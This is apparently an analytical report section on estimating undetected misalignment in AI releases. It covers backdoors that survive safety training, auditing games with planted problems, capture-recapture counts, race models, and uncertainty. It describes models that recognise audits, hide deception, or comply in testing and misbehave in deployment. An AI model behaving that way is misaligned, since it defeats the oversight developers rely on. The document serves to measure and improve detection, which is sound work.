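| Safety training often fails to remove a backdoor when the trainer doesn't know its trigger | Measurement, on small open models |

In the toy model, reward hacking is the fastest-growing failure that the developer corrects. If deception grew only as fast as reward hacking, true alignment among the failures arising at each size would settle at two thirds. If deception grew more slowly, true alignment would approach 100%.

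For the backdoor measurement, Canale trained five Qwen2.5 models to give a hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. When the training left the trigger out, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. This suggests routine safety training won't reliably clear old cases that nobody has identified, so there is little reason to assume a high *d*. However, Canale put the backdoor in a frozen add-on that later training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

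Canale also found that the computing power needed to correct visible problems (false answers and risky stated preferences) grew more slowly than model size. But these experiments didn't measure how detection changes with size, so they provide no value of *p* for the theorem. Canale also cites an experiment that showed the opposite trend from the toy model. With a lie detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama-3 model to 14% in the largest. Detection won't necessarily fall as models grow, but a fall is possible and is something to test for at each release.

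### Planting problems at every release

A developer can separate *s* from *n* by measuring *s* directly. At each release, it runs an auditing game on copies of the new model, then divides the number of natural problems found by the share of planted problems caught. Here, each distinct problem counts as a case, so one model can have several.

Suppose auditors find 12 natural problems in one release and six in the next. If they catch 40 of 50 planted problems in the first release but only 20 of 50 in the second, sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%, and the estimated total is still 15 even though they found half as many natural problems. If they had caught 40 of 50 again, the second total would have been 7.5, an improvement. Even with 50 planted problems, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for a sensitivity of 20 out of 50 runs from about 27% to 55%, which puts the second total between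 11 and 22, before allowing for chance in the six natural findings.

Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, but this affects the estimated level of missed problems more than the trend. If auditors were only half as good at catching natural problems as planted ones in both releases, the totals would be 30 and 30 instead of 15 and 15, and the developer would still be right that nothing had improved. The trend is wrong only if the difference in how easy the two kinds are to find changes between releases, for example because the newer model recognises audits and the copies with planted problems don't use that ability to hide.

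A developer could keep a common core of planted problems across releases and add new ones each time, reporting results on the two separately. The core is needed for comparison, since a fall in sensitivity on an entirely new set might just reflect harder problems. New problems are needed because auditors and tools will adapt to a set that stays the same.

A forecast of *n* made without auditing the finished model would provide a cross-check. *Alignment Forecasting* has an AI agent inspect a fine-tuning dataset and score how coherently it pushes a model towards a particular failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A regression combines these scores with the failure's base rate and the model's own rate before fine-tuning. The forecasts were significantly better than chance, but the method is trained on failures that evaluations detected, so it can miss the kinds of failure that those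 evaluations miss.

### Capture-recapture with two auditors

Biologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed. It could also work for auditors, who would not need to plant problems to use it.

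Suppose one auditor finds 20 problems in a model and another, working separately, finds 15, including ten of the same ones. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 20. If that auditor also finds half of all problems, 15 must be half the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together they found 25 different problems, so an estimated five remain unseen. Because the counts are so small, the 95% range is roughly zero to 11.

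The estimate also depends on matching the findings correctly. If the auditors described two of the shared problems so differently that nobody recognized them as shared, the counted overlap would be eight and the estimated total would rise to 37.5.

Correlation between the auditors usually causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose the model has another 20 problems that neither auditor can detect, perhaps because both rely on the model's written reasoning. The counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be five unseen problems when the real number was 25. Milder correlation also leads to an underestimate. In the earlier example of two checks run on 100 planted problems, each caught 80, and both caught 68. Capture-recapture would give an estimate of 80 × 80/68, or about 94 problems, of which two were unseen, but both checks missed the same eight.

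Two auditors can't correct for this from their own results. They provide three counts: ten problems found only by the first auditor, five only by the second and ten by both. Those counts are just enough to estimate the total number of problems and each auditor's sensitivity, but not the correlation between the auditors. Four auditors would provide 15 counts, which leaves some data for estimating correlation. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) presents a version of capture–recapture for correlated inspectors, but even that can't reveal a kind of problem that nobody finds.

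*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates of the number of software defects with the actual numbers and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four. An estimate from two similar auditors is therefore best treated as a minimum. Auditors who specialise in different problems can produce an estimate that is too high, because their findings overlap so little.

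### How competition lowers detection

Competition can affect every term in the accumulation equation. A developer in a hurry may spend less time on alignment, which raises *n*, and less time on testing, which lowers *s*. More frequent releases also leave less time for later discovery, so a discovery rate of 20% over four months becomes about 5% over one month.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe development can be detected. Two developers compete for a large prize and earn smaller benefits each round. An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of safety measures, but has a chance $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out its gains. It also has a chance $p_{fo}$ each round of being found out and earning nothing for that round.

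In a short race, only the prize matters. A safe developer gets half of it against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, *v* times as quickly, and keeps it with probability 1 − $p_r$. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

but developers who copy successful strategies will favour safety only if

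$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

For *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off developing safely, yet unsafe development takes over.

Neither threshold contains $p_{fo}$, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's earnings. With the paper's values, earnings over a 100-round race total at most 400, compared with a prize of 10,000. Over a million rounds they could reach four million, and a high enough chance of detection makes unsafe development rare. Better detection may therefore do little to discourage unsafe development in a short race unless developers who are caught also risk losing the prize.

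Regulators can face poor incentives too. *Both eyes open* (2023) models regulators of different quality and sets the low-quality ones' detection rate to zero. It compares paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch with giving every regulator a payment that the government can take back if it discovers wrongdoing the regulator was responsible for preventing. The second scheme penalises misses directly, but only when someone discovers them later, so it also depends on *d*.

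An illustrative calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests how testing time might shrink. Three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit on research. If a racing lab released four models at equal steps along this capability scale, Gan's equations imply that it would have 11 months before the first release, then gaps of 4.1, 1.9 and 1.0 months. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the scale, where the gaps are shortest.

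Gan's hazard equation has no term for detection, but we can add a simple one. If testing finds problems at a constant rate *h*, sensitivity after testing for time *T* is

$$s = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

If the lab spends a fixed share of each gap between models on testing and reaches 80% sensitivity for the second model, sensitivity would fall to 53% for the third and 33% for the fourth. The common limit would lengthen the final gap to only about 1.5 months, because it adds most of the time to earlier gaps. A minimum testing period would protect sensitivity more directly.

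The formula would be far too optimistic for a misaligned model that always complies in testing but might still cause harm in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes such a model.

Competition can also delay the development of new tests. Bova and colleagues simulate developers who invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under pressure. The early tests stay accurate for a while, but their sensitivity drops sharply once systems become too capable for them. Bova and colleagues warn that the early success could make the danger seem well understood. Developers who start late are also worse off, because they have less time to build tests and less data on how quickly the danger is growing. The simulations cover dangerous abilities, not misalignment, and Bova and colleagues expect the cut in investment but have not measured it.

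Evidence about how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and a greater risk of a setback. Falling behind led participants to make more unsafe choices. Risk models may therefore have reason to assume lower sensitivity for a developer that is behind than for the leader, though a laboratory game can't determine how much lower.

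### Reporting the uncertainty

A single value for each parameter would hide how little anyone knows about it. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024) collected 2,328 published sensitivity figures for AI tools that look for software vulnerabilities. The figures averaged 74% but ranged from 7% to 100%. Using only the average would imply that every tool misses 26% of vulnerabilities, but the highest reported miss rate was 93%.

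The usual remedy for uncertain parameters is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every parameter at random from a distribution, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. A smaller version that shows the idea gives each of four parameters three equally likely values, again illustrative, and calculates the undetected total after four releases for all 81 combinations.

| Parameter | Values | Undetected total as this parameter varies, with others at their middle values | Share of variance due to this parameter alone |
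| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of misalignment per release | 5%, 10%, 20% | 0.06 to 0.22 | 49% |
| Fall in sensitivity per release | 0, 10, 20 points | 0.06 to 0.16 | 25% |
| Sensitivity at the first release | 90%, 80%, 70% | 0.08 to 0.14 | 8% |
| Later discovery rate | 40%, 20%, 0% | 0.09 to 0.14 | 6% |

The median total is 0.10, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.03 to 0.28. The last column shows how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if the assessor learned that row's parameter exactly. The chance of misalignment accounts for the most variance here, followed by how quickly sensitivity falls. Interactions between parameters account for the remaining 12%.

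That ranking changes if the assessor also uses the developer's record of detections. Suppose the record shows that the checks catch an average of 0.04 cases per release. The expected number of misses per release is then 0.04 × (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is 0.01 if sensitivity is 80% and 0.16 if it is 20%. Because the record fixes the product of *s* and *n*, a low sensitivity implies a high chance of misalignment, and sensitivity becomes the most important number to measure. The assessor should therefore give less weight to combinations that fit the record badly, instead of treating all 81 as equally plausible.

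Drawing parameters independently can also make the range too narrow. A model that hides well would lower both *s* and *d*, so low values of the two should tend to occur together. Drawing sensitivity independently for each release can narrow the range too. Suppose sensitivity is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, and each of four releases has a 10% chance of misalignment. If the assessor draws sensitivity once and uses it for all four, the standard deviation of the undetected total is 0.08. Drawing it again for each release halves that to 0.04, because high and low draws partly cancel. Uncertainty about how good the audit is shouldn't cancel this way, because it will be much the same at every release.

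Assessors can also report how often the uncertainty would change a decision. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) does this for a developer choosing between releasing a model publicly and giving it to defenders first. It makes 150 random draws for each new model and reports the share of draws in which giving defenders early access is better. It also reports 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges for its other results. In the example above, a developer with a limit of 0.2 undetected cases would exceed it in 16 of the 81 combinations, or 20%.
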